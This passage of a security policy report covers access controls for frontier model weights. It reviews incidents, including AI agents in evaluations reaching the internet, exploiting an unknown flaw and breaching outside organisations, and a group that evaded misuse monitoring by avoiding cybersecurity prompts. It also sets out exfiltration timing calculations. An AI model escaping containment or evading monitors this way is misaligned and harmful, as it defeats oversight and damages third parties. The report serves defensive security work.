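| Evaluation firm | Use an unreleased model, often with safeguards off | The developer for the model, the firm for the test environment | The developer sees the model's output, the firm sees network traffic | The developer, when the test ends |

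Of the four, only the cloud host normally needs the weights on its machines. Anthropic offers its Claude models directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI (*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, Anthropic, 2025). Selling through a cloud company generally requires putting a copy of the weights on its hardware. Some of the host's administrators may then have effective access to the weights that the developer can't list.

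Developers also depend on vendors for ordinary office software. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026, outside researchers used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) adds that the researchers reached pay details and Slack messages. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach source code or model weights, and that it had detected some of the activity before they reported it.

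### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would let about forty companies use Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, so they could strengthen their defences before a wider release. A few people in a private Discord channel started using it the same day.

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's description of how a group reached the model. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, and so already had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software. The group guessed the new model's online address from the format Anthropic had used for earlier ones, which it knew from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that works with several AI developers. The account describes no software flaw.

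Knowing a model's address shouldn't be enough to use it. The contractor's account probably worked on any model whose address its holder knew, including models not assigned to the contractor. The group had to guess Mythos's address, which suggests that nobody had given it to the contractor, and the person told Bloomberg that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models too. It's also possible that the contractor was supposed to be testing Mythos, and that the only fault was letting friends share a genuine account. Anthropic's statement at the time didn't settle the question.

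The access lasted at least two weeks. The group could still use the model when Bloomberg published *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) on 21 April, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Bloomberg learned of the access from a person who backed up the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's wording implies this person was the contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests it heard from the journalists first, though its monitoring may have picked up something it didn't mention. Anthropic had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

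The group told Bloomberg it had avoided cybersecurity prompts so that Anthropic wouldn't notice, and had instead asked for things like simple websites. A monitor that checks prompts for signs of misuse wouldn't flag those requests. Anthropic could have compared the accounts using Mythos with a list of accounts approved for it. That check doesn't depend on what people type, but it would miss unapproved people using an approved account.

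These reports describe the group using the model but not obtaining its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a policy essay, calls the episode a reported breach of Anthropic's systems, which goes further than Anthropic's own statement. The failure was still serious, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos over what people could do by using it, and the restriction failed on the first day.

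David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the forty companies probably had access, so a leak was nearly inevitable. His estimate seems reasonable for companies the size of Microsoft and Apple. He also said that China must already have got in, but the only evidence he offered was how easily the Discord group had done so.

### Irregular's test environments

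In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that a model had reached the public internet during a security test and got into an outside organisation's systems. All three had hired Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests models before release, and Irregular ran the test environments.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for signs of internet access. Anthropic started the search on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July.

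Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, and neither company knew that this was false. Anthropic wrote that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would also have helped. Anthropic promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

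In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. It had happened in January, in a test built by the same partner. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Some of the test environments had therefore been open for at least six months before anyone noticed.

According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular meant to isolate the tests, but a misconfiguration in the testing environment left them connected. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Meta confirmed a misconfiguration by its evaluator had given its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access. Meta has not released a full incident report.

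Irregular agreed that internet access had been "unintentionally made available". However, its *Addressing Recent Incidents* traced the issue to a single test scenario and described the later disclosures as the same issue that Anthropic had first reported. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for the scenario and did not notice that it matched a real website's address.

That explanation fits OpenAI's case and one of Anthropic's, but Anthropic wrote that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The connection must also have been open in at least two other incidents, where the name wasn't the problem. A better name would have protected one company but left the connection open.

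OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is a separate matter, because it began in an internal evaluation on a network OpenAI ran, and the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Irregular wasn't involved, as ComplexDiscovery points out, although The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) counts the break-in among the breaches it blames on Irregular. That headline is accurate only if OpenAI's breach is instead the smaller of its two failures that summer, which it disclosed on 4 August and which happened in a network it had hired someone else to run.

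The UK government's AI Security Institute had a third kind of problem, also disclosed in August. It had deliberately turned on internet access to make its tests realistic, but hadn't told the models how they could use it. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. The institute, unlike Irregular and its clients, knew the models had internet access, but it misjudged what they would do with it.

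### Who should have checked

Irregular ran the environments, so it was best placed to close the connection. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called this a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). But the developers had supplied models with their usual safeguards reduced, which made the network setting much more important than in an ordinary test. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on that one setting.

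That spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and had cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing weights. It wrote that this effort had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". Similarly, newer security rules had not covered Microsoft's old test tenant.

Nobody has published the contracts, so outsiders can't tell which company had promised to verify the setting. A sensible division would make the testing firm responsible for the setting and require the developer to see proof of it before supplying the model. Two careful companies that each assume the other has checked can do worse than a single company that knows nobody else will check.

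The check also has to test the connection directly, because waiting for an incident is a very slow way to find a fault. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing an affected one. A program inside the test environment could have found the fault in seconds by trying to open a public website.

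### What a developer can require

At the end of August, Anthropic set out practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. By default, the test environment may connect only to the interface it uses to query the model, and the keys for that interface stay outside the environment. The tester verifies this before every evaluation and has the model try to escape, under close human supervision. Each prompt includes the limits of the exercise as instructions, and a monitor ends any run that breaks them.

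These rules would very probably have caught the open connection at Irregular, but a simple test can miss a narrower gap. ComplexDiscovery describes another testing firm, Frontier Security, whose network blocked most of the internet but left GitHub reachable because the environment needed software packages. Trying one public website wouldn't have revealed this gap, so the tester has to try each permitted destination and see what else it offers.

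Anthropic's practices for testers don't mention named users or expiry dates, which matter more in a case like Mythos. If each person has their own account with a list of permitted models, the developer can refuse requests for other models and trace misuse to one account. People can still share their logins, but they can't easily hide whose login was used.

Expiry dates help because the developer often doesn't hear when a partner's employee leaves. Anthropic later added roughly 150 organisations to the Mythos programme, bringing the total to about 190, according to Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. Suppose each gives 50 employees access and a tenth of them leave every year. If nobody closes any accounts, 950 will belong to former employees after a year. If accounts expire after 30 days unless the partner renews them by name, only about 40 will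 at any one time. The figures for employees and departures are invented, and many partners would block a former employee's login themselves. But expiry dates also make forgotten accounts easier to notice, because anyone who still needs one will be refused access and is likely to complain.

Logs are harder to share. Irregular pointed out that ordinary monitoring tools flag far too much during a security test, because the models are supposed to do things that look like attacks. This argument is good for the models' actions but weaker for network connections. In a sealed environment, any connection except the one to the model is a fault, so an alarm on those connections should rarely be false. The testing firm could send that alarm to the developer too.

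Partners have their own reasons for keeping logs private. A bank that uses a model to find security flaws in its software won't want the developer to store a list of them. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for business customers that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, which means Anthropic doesn't keep the customer's data. That protects the bank but leaves no records to search later. Anthropic found its incidents only because it had kept the transcripts, so a developer should probably insist on keeping them whenever outsiders test an unreleased model.

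### What it costs to keep testers out

A developer could avoid most of these problems by doing all its testing itself, but it would then be assessing its own work, with fewer ideas about what to test. Anthropic wrote that its partners offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone. The UK institute has also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, according to OpenAI. A company with a release date to meet may be less eager than an outside tester to find weaknesses in such safeguards.

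Tighter rules leave testers less time. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. An automated connection check would barely affect that schedule, but a four-hour search for ways out would use 6 to 8% of it. Anthropic suggests doing the lengthy searches before the evaluations begin, which helps only if developers bring testers in earlier. A few hours' delay seems minor compared with what an open connection led to.

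Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. Irregular argued that controlled access is sometimes critical for this reason, but Semafor reports that it has since cut off access entirely until it has a new containment process. Anthropic will still consider tests with internet access if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. That seems better than a permanent ban, provided that someone has deliberately allowed the connection and is monitoring it.

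The Next Web blamed the industry's dependence on one small company, Irregular, more than the misconfiguration. A mistake at Irregular could indeed affect three developers at once, but spreading the work over ten firms would create ten networks to check, and some of the firms would probably be less experienced. Sharing a supplier also helped the warning reach OpenAI, which Irregular told two days after hearing from Anthropic.

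Restricting access to the weights hinders testers much less, because most tests need only a model's answers. The main exceptions are tests that retrain a model to see how dangerous it could become. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI did this retraining itself and had outside assessors review its methods and results. It did so to avoid repeating expensive work, not to protect the weights, which were going to be public anyway. The same arrangement would let outsiders scrutinise a closed model without receiving a copy, though they would have to trust the developer to run the experiments honestly.

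## Controls on access to weights and sensitive tooling

Hardly anyone at an AI developer needs to open the model weights, its most valuable file. This makes access easier to restrict than at a bank, where thousands of employees open customer accounts every day, or at a ministry, where officials need to read its papers to do their work. RAND considers weights easier to secure than a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect. Many more people need to know the architecture, and an engineer can memorize it.

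In other ways a developer has a harder job. Training keeps producing new checkpoints, each worth stealing. Researchers rewrite the programs that read them so often that an access rule may block an experiment within days of being written. AI agents start and finish work too quickly for a manager to approve each one.

### Fewer copies

Deleting a copy is the most direct remedy for access sprawl because it removes every route to that copy, including routes nobody has found. Brindle kept its best checkpoint, along with its variants and copies, in eighteen places. With a 2% yearly chance of exposure in each, the chance of at least one exposure in a year was about 30%. If Brindle deletes twelve of them, that chance falls to about 11%, even if nobody corrects any settings.

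Brindle could delete each checkpoint after 60 days unless a researcher gives a reason to keep it. It could also store some fine-tuned variants as small files of changes that are useless without the original weights. This only works for fine-tuning methods that leave most of the weights unchanged.

This control fails when the developer forgets a copy, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Encrypting each checkpoint with its own key can help, because Brindle can then make every encrypted copy unreadable, wherever it is, by destroying the key. Copies that somebody has already decrypted and saved would still be readable. Destroying the wrong key could also wipe out a training run worth $100 million, so Brindle would want strict rules about who can destroy keys.

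### Narrow interfaces

An interface is a program that lets people use model weights without having permission to read the weight files. A researcher can send it test questions and get answers, or name a checkpoint and a dataset and have it produce a fine-tuned model that stays in the store. With an interface, most of the thirty people who could read Brindle's checkpoint store could do their work without that permission.

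RAND advises keeping the interface's code simple, with as little outside software as possible. Researchers will want it to do more. Someone studying how a model works may ask to see its intermediate calculations, and someone else may ask to run their own code next to the model. Granting the second request effectively gives read access to the weights, because the code can copy them out in pieces. The nightly job that 200 engineers could edit had the same problem.

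An interface also leaves its administrators with a great deal of power. Brindle has to protect the program, the machine it runs on and the scheduler that starts it as carefully as it protects the checkpoint store.

### Access that expires

Expiry reduces privilege creep by making removal the default. Tomas needed about 5 permissions at a time but ended up with 50, because Brindle took five years on average to remove each one. If his permissions instead expired after 90 days unless he renewed them, an unneeded permission would last about 45 days on average, and he would hold roughly 5 + 10 × 45/365, or 6.2.

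With this expiry period, each six-month project would need about two renewals. Across Brindle's sixty staff, that comes to 1,200 a year, or five every working day. Daily expiry would require about 75,000 a year, and managers would soon approve them without checking. Brindle should therefore use very short expiry periods only for the weights and the most sensitive tooling.

Expiring access carries a risk that people who still need it will ask for a much longer period. The day after the link to Microsoft's 38 TB of data expired, somebody at the company extended it by thirty years.

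Expiring access suits agents better than people because an agent's task has a clear end. Brindle can give each agent its own identity, with only the permissions that its task requires and its user already has, and a secret that stops working when the task finishes. Expiry doesn't remove copies of a checkpoint that somebody has already made. A secret that expires during a training run can stop the run, so the software has to renew it automatically while the job is running.

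### Multi-party authorization

In a May 2025 account of its safeguards, Anthropic described a fairly strict version of this control. An employee who needs access to weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets approval from a second person at the time. The permission then expires automatically.

If each of twelve approved readers has a 1% yearly chance of an attacker taking over their account, the chance of losing at least one account in a year is about 11%, and the chance of losing at least two is about 0.6%. An attacker who needs two accounts would also have to control both at the same time. These figures assume that the takeovers are independent, but one convincing fake login page could catch several colleagues at once.

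A bigger weakness of requiring approval is that approvers get used to saying yes. If staff make 50 requests a day and one a year is malicious, the approver has to spot one bad request in about 18,000. A dishonest researcher with a real project will also have a good reason to give. Approvers can still help by checking specifics, such as whether the experiment needs that particular checkpoint, and by refusing overly broad requests.

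Programs read weights at all hours, and nobody can approve every read, so a second person has to approve changes to the programs instead. Anthropic reported that it required additional reviews for some code changes and used its model Claude to help review routine changes. That seems reasonable for minor edits, but a developer should keep a human reviewer for code that touches weights. A model reviewing an agent's work may miss the same errors the agent did, especially if both are the same model.

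### Separate compartments

A compartment is a group of machines and accounts with its own administrators and secrets. If Brindle puts training, evaluation and serving in separate compartments, an intruder who becomes administrator of the evaluation machines gains no permissions in the other two. This separation removes arrows from the access graph, which limits how small permissions can combine.

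Shared services restore access paths between compartments. OpenAI's agents used a package server that many workloads relied on, and later read 956 secrets from a single store. Brindle should therefore split its secret store into the same compartments as its machines, and keep the credentials for its monitoring tools where no monitored system can reach them. One engineer with administrator accounts in all three compartments would also undo much of the benefit of separating them.

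Two layers of security can protect against a wrong setting much better than one. If each has a 2% yearly chance of a mistake that opens it, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of both happening in a year is 0.04%. RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Keeping layers independent is difficult, because a company that configures both from one template may make the same mistake in each.

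### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. It is the only one of these controls that takes advantage of how large the weights are. The time in seconds to send a file of *S* bytes at *R* bits per second is:

t = 8*S* / *R*

Sending a 2 TB checkpoint takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the developer time to respond. As an example of a realistic response time, in September 2026 OpenAI took a little under three hours from its first alert to stop an agent that had got onto the internet.

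| Limit | Time to send 2 TB | Share sent after three hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | All of it |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 68% |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 7% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 0.7% |

An attacker can halve these exfiltration times by storing each parameter in one byte instead of two. The limit also has to apply to total outbound traffic, because if each channel has its own limit, using ten channels cuts the time by nine-tenths.

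RAND's experts argued about this control more heatedly than about most others. Some said it was extremely useful for preventing theft and wouldn't interfere with legitimate work. Others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm that work. Both sides may be right about different systems. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 100 Mbit/s can carry around three million tokens a second, ignoring overhead, which is enough for 100,000 people to each receive 30 tokens a second. Serving text therefore fits under a fairly low bandwidth limit, but serving video or moving training data doesn't.

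Legitimate transfers of the weights are the biggest difficulty with limiting the connection's speed. Brindle can't wait 18.5 days to send a new model to its second data centre, so it needs a faster route, and a thief could use that route too. Brindle should open it only for an approved transfer to a named destination. Copying the weights to a portable drive also bypasses the limited connection, and copying them between two storage accounts at the same cloud company may bypass it too.

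A patient thief can stay far below the limit. At 1 Mbit/s, copying out the checkpoint would take about six months, and Google took nineteen months to find Linwei Ding's earliest uploads. Brindle should therefore also track the total data sent to each destination over several months.

Anthropic called its own limits "preliminary" in 2025 and expected to lower them over time until stealing weights undetected became very difficult. It reported that setting the limits had already made it better at detecting and responding to problems, because it had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

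### Hardware that decrypts weights only for approved code

Encryption protects a stored checkpoint, but a model has to be decrypted to run, and at that point an administrator of the machine can usually read it. Confidential computing is a way of closing this gap with special processors. At Brindle it would work like this:

1. Brindle stores the weights encrypted and keeps the key in a separate key service.
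2. When a machine starts the model-serving program, its processor calculates a fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs.
4. If they match, the service releases the key to that processor, which decrypts the weights in memory that the machine's administrators can't read.

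Changing one character of the program changes its fingerprint. The engineer who runs Brindle's scheduler could still start a program of her own, but it wouldn't get the key because its fingerprint would be different. This also protects against a cloud company's staff, whose access a developer otherwise can't control.

The hardware can't verify that approved code is safe. If the serving program has a flaw that lets users extract the weights, the processor will still decrypt them for it. Anyone who can add a fingerprint to the list can also approve a program that copies the weights, so changes to the list need a second person's approval. Somebody with physical access to the machine may be able to attack the chip itself. Research code that changes twenty times a day would need twenty approvals, so this control is much easier to apply to serving than to research.

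RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right strategic next step. In mid-2024, RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production use.

### What RAND asks for at each level

Each level in RAND's benchmarks includes everything in the levels below it and adds more of these controls. The table lists the measures most relevant to access.

| Level | People and accounts | Weights and copies | Monitoring |
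|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Least privilege, limits on shared accounts, a second proof of identity at login | Weights stay inside the company, with encryption where practical | An access log |
| SL2 | Physical security keys for sensitive actions | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system, control over copies | Logs of every sensitive interaction |
| SL3 | Fewer authorised people, multi-party authorization | A central store, dedicated devices, interfaces that resist copying | Regular human checks and automated detection of unusual activity |
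| SL4 | Secure hardware for anyone with access, occasional integrity tests of staff | Isolated storage, egress limits enforced by hardware, confidential computing | Logs protected by hardware, staged attempts to steal the weights |
| SL5 | Supervision of everyone with physical access | A completely isolated network except for production use, no way to recover a lost key | Rigorous device inspections |

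The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. They also agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones provided the most protection. RAND's levels are therefore more useful for identifying measures a developer has left out than for judging how much protection any one control provides.

These measures protect ideas much less effectively than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These insights are valuable. From 2012 to 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. But insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and some are short enough to explain over lunch. An egress limit of 10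 Mbit/s won't stop someone from sending out an insight that fits in a paragraph, because the text is too small for the limit to matter.

The report's main principle for protecting insights is to divide them into compartments, so that fewer people know the whole of any important technique. This restricts everyday conversation between researchers, whereas interfaces to the weights don't. A developer can reasonably choose a high security level for its weights and a lower one for its insights, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest. But someone who obtains the weights may be able to work out some of the techniques behind them.

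### What developers say they do

Companies publish commitments about how they will control access to weights and sensitive tooling, and their own descriptions of the controls they already use. Outsiders have checked very little of either.

Anthropic described its controls in fair detail in 2025. It said the controls already mentioned were among more than 100 new ones, but did not list them all. It reported that 5.2% of its staff worked in security and related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% it had expected to need, and acknowledged that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design and suggested improvements, and Anthropic held several general security certifications that required audits. These provide some independent checking, but outsiders can't tell from a general certificate how quickly data can leave the machines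 that hold the weights.

The main document on current commitments is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff. The policy also recommends measures for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research, including security roughly in line with SL4 and controls strong enough to restrain even a company's chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to those recommendations unilaterally, and that the goals in its published safety roadmap are "not hard commitments".

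In a 2024 post on its infrastructure, OpenAI said it required approval from several people for access to stored research weights and blocked outgoing connections except to approved destinations. After the July 2026 incident, it promised to tighten access to weights further. The incident shows outsiders unusually clearly how such controls perform under attack. The agents got out through the package server, which needed internet access.

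The other three companies have said less about specific controls:

- **Google DeepMind:** its February 2025 safety framework recommended security in line with RAND's levels, from SL2 for models that could substantially help with weapons or cyberattacks up to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research.
- **Meta:** its 2025 framework said it would limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and access to a critical-risk one to a small number of experts.
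- **xAI:** its August 2025 framework described its security as sufficient to stop a motivated attacker that isn't a state from stealing critical model information.

All three documents are more than a year old, and the companies may have revised them. As written, Google DeepMind's recommendations are the easiest to test, because RAND lists measures for each level. Meta doesn't say how many people are in its core team, and readers have to take xAI's conclusion on trust. Anthropic gives more detail, which makes it easier to criticise but isn't evidence that its weights are safer.

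### The insiders Anthropic's standard leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, introduced in May 2025, protects models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. In the March 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised to mitigate most insider risk and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, shortly before the standard took effect, it widened the exclusion to cover all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

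The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The standard still covers basic insiders, who have no persistent access and can't request temporary access. The definition doesn't mention skill, so an employee with no hacking experience counts as sophisticated if he can request access.

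Excess permissions therefore shrink the group of employees that the standard covers. If Brindle used this definition, Tomas would have been a basic insider on his first day, become a sophisticated one as soon as Brindle gave him access to the checkpoint store, and stayed one after his project ended because nobody removed the permission. A company with severe access sprawl could meet the standard more easily than a careful one, because the standard would require it to defend against fewer of its employees.

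Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". It argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. In its view, the relatively few employees who could steal the weights added little to that risk. For AI that automates research, Anthropic was more worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

This argument is coherent, but it mostly concerns the likelihood of a theft rather than its severity. One employee who sells or publishes the weights could give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic also didn't say how many employees its definition excluded, so outsiders can't judge whether "relatively small" means twenty people or several hundred.

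The exclusion may matter less in practice than it seems to. Two-party control is aimed at insiders who can request access, and Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing weights. But both measures were voluntary, because Anthropic's standard didn't require it to stop those insiders.

### The cost to research

Approvals take little staff time, but waiting for them can be expensive. Suppose Brindle's staff make 20 requests a day for access to weights, and each takes five minutes from the requester and five from the approver. That comes to 3.3 hours a day, or 0.7% of the working time of sixty people. If a training run stalls at night and its chips cost $5,000 an hour, a 40-minute wait for an approver costs about $3,300. Brindle can avoid most such waits by letting an approved program restart the run from the last checkpoint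 without showing anyone the weights.

Good measurements of how much these controls hinder work are hard to find. RAND's experts gave widely varying estimates of how much the SL4 and SL5 measures would harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Anthropic wrote that its stricter code reviews had not significantly slowed engineering, but gave no figures. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its security work was delaying research. A developer could measure much of this effect itself by recording how long people wait for access and how many experiments they abandon.

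The clearest public example of security work delaying a model came in November 2026, when Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The main reasons were to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the delay could grow if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

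Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on advancing its models. The delay and the staff move were for both security and alignment, so nobody can say how much of either went to security alone. The announcement also describes Anthropic's own plans, and six weeks of effort doesn't guarantee six weeks' worth of improvement.

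The delay suggests that a developer should build these controls before it needs them. Adding an interface between research projects is inconvenient, but it costs far less than stopping a frontier model while engineers add one. Competition makes it tempting to wait. Anthropic's 2026 policy argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

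### Whether the controls matter against states

A sceptic could say that these controls stop only attackers who were never the main worry. Intelligence agencies can collect software flaws that nobody else knows about, for which RAND reported market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million each. An agency with fifty such flaws can get through many of the software barriers that would stop an attacker with two. It can also recruit employees, sometimes without their realising whom they are helping. Some of RAND's experts thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

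Expiring permissions and approval forms can stop some attacks by states, which have good reasons not to use their best methods every time. Each use of a secret flaw risks revealing it. The state-linked hackers who read Microsoft executives' email began with a guessed password, and RAND describes how a group based in China got into the US government's personnel office with a credential stolen from a subcontractor. These controls still won't make an internet-connected system safe from a determined and capable state, which RAND judged in 2024 to be beyond what off-the-shelf products and standard practice could do.

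Some controls also remain useful after an attacker has compromised the software. A state can't steal a checkpoint that the developer has deleted. A hardware limit on outgoing data still applies to someone who has taken over every program on the machine. If access requires two people, the state has to recruit or deceive both. These controls don't make theft impossible, but they make it slower and easier to notice, which matters most against the many state operations that aren't a top priority.

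The gap between states and other attackers is also narrowing. OpenAI's agents found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw in June 2026 without government help. As more people gain access to such skill, developers should rely less on software being flawless and more on limiting what an intruder can reach.

### An order of adoption

RAND recommends getting one security level working properly before spending heavily on the next, while starting early on anything that takes years. Within that advice, a sensible order for access controls is:

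1. **Find and delete copies.** This is cheap, and RAND calls bringing the remaining copies into a few controlled systems a prerequisite for many other protections.
2. **Set a rough egress limit.** It gives some protection against permissions that nobody has found yet, and it shows the developer where its data goes.
3. **Make access expire.** Start with people and agents that can read weights, run jobs as another identity or open the secret store.
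4. **Build the interfaces.** Move evaluators and most researchers onto them, then remove direct read access.
5. **Require a second person.** Apply this to the remaining direct access, to changes in code that touches weights, and to large transfers.
6. **Separate the compartments.** Divide the secret stores and shared services as well as the machines.
7. **Require approved code.** Begin with serving, where programs change least often.

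The steps come in this order because each early one leaves less for the later ones to handle. An approver can't properly read three hundred requests a day, so multi-party authorization works best after the interfaces have removed the need for most requests. Egress limits can also be much stricter at that point, because fewer people have a legitimate reason to move large files.

There are two exceptions. A developer should require a second person's approval from the start for any action that can expose every checkpoint at once, such as a change to the storage template or the master keys. It should also choose hardware that supports confidential computing when it plans a new data centre, even if it won't use the feature for a year or two, because replacing thousands of chips later would be expensive.

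## Measuring drift between intended and actual access

Brindle could put all of these controls in place in January and still have quite different permissions by June, because engineers add exceptions, projects end, researchers save new checkpoints and cloud companies update their services. To measure this drift, Brindle has to keep recording and comparing intended and effective access.

### From a list of copies to a list of differences

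The work starts with a list of every copy of the weights. Brindle can search its storage for very large files and, separately, go through the job scheduler's records for every program that wrote a checkpoint. Two searches also give a rough estimate of what both of them missed. If one finds *a* copies, the other finds *b*, and *m* copies turn up in both, the estimated total is:

N ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

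Suppose the storage search finds 15 copies, the scheduler's records lead to 12, and 10 copies turn up in both. Brindle has seen 17 different copies, and the estimate is 15 × 12 / 10 = 18, so about one is still missing. The formula assumes that the searches are independent, but both could easily miss a copy on an old test machine that nobody uses, so the true number is probably higher. OpenAI's late discovery of a checkpoint in July 2026 involved a little-used copy of this kind.

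Next, somebody writes down who should be able to read, use or administer each copy, for what purpose and until when. Starting from the current settings would turn every existing mistake into policy. Entries that describe a purpose, such as "evaluators testing this checkpoint", also stay accurate longer than names, which go out of date when people change teams.

Software can work out effective access from an access graph, but collecting the data for the graph takes a lot of effort. Shen points out that firewalls, file systems, databases and web servers use different permission models, and that each web server records permissions in its own format. Brindle needs a translation program for each format, and the graph will leave out any system that lacks one.

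If *I* is the set of intended readers and *E* is the set of effective readers, the comparison gives two lists:

excess = *E* − *I*

missing = *I* − *E*

Brindle intended eight identities to read its best checkpoint, but twenty-three could, an excess of fifteen. Identities that should have access but lack it also matter, because people who can't get in tend to borrow a colleague's login.

Somebody has to investigate each difference, but many have the same cause, which reduces the work. Eleven of Brindle's fifteen come from one key in a shared folder, and the other four come from one scheduler rule. Deleting the key file and replacing the key fixes the eleven. Sometimes the list is wrong. If one of the eleven researchers does need the checkpoint, Brindle should add her to the list with a reason and an end date.

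This step is also the easiest to cheat on, because the quickest way to clear a difference is to add it to the list of intended access. A busy engineer with fifteen differences to clear might do that for all of them. A second person should approve every addition, and Brindle should track the length of the list as well as the number of differences. Brindle then repeats the whole exercise, including the search for copies.

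### Five measures

These five measures are enough to tell whether access is getting better or worse. Brindle's figures are invented.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Brindle | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective readers | Identities that can reach the weights by any route | 23, with 8 intended | A route with one step counts the same as a route with five |
| Permissions unused for 90 days | Unused permissions divided by all permissions | 900 of 1,200, or 75% | A backup program that reads everything each night appears to need everything |
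| Age of exceptions | Days since someone first granted each exception | Median 70, oldest 410 | Renewing an exception may reset its age |
| Copies missing from the list | Unlisted copies that a search finds, plus an estimate of those it missed | 3 found, about 1 more estimated | Both searches may miss the same copy |
| Time to revoke | Time from the decision until the last route stops working | 26 hours | Closing an account may leave a saved key or a running job working |

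The share of unused permissions is the easiest measure to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread, because a permission that is rarely used may still be necessary. Brindle may need an emergency account only once every two years, and removing it would be a mistake. Comparing a program's permissions with its source code, as Yeboah-Duako and Datta did, avoids this problem because a job that runs once a year keeps the permissions its code requires. This method doesn't work for employees, because there is no source code that specifies what access they need.

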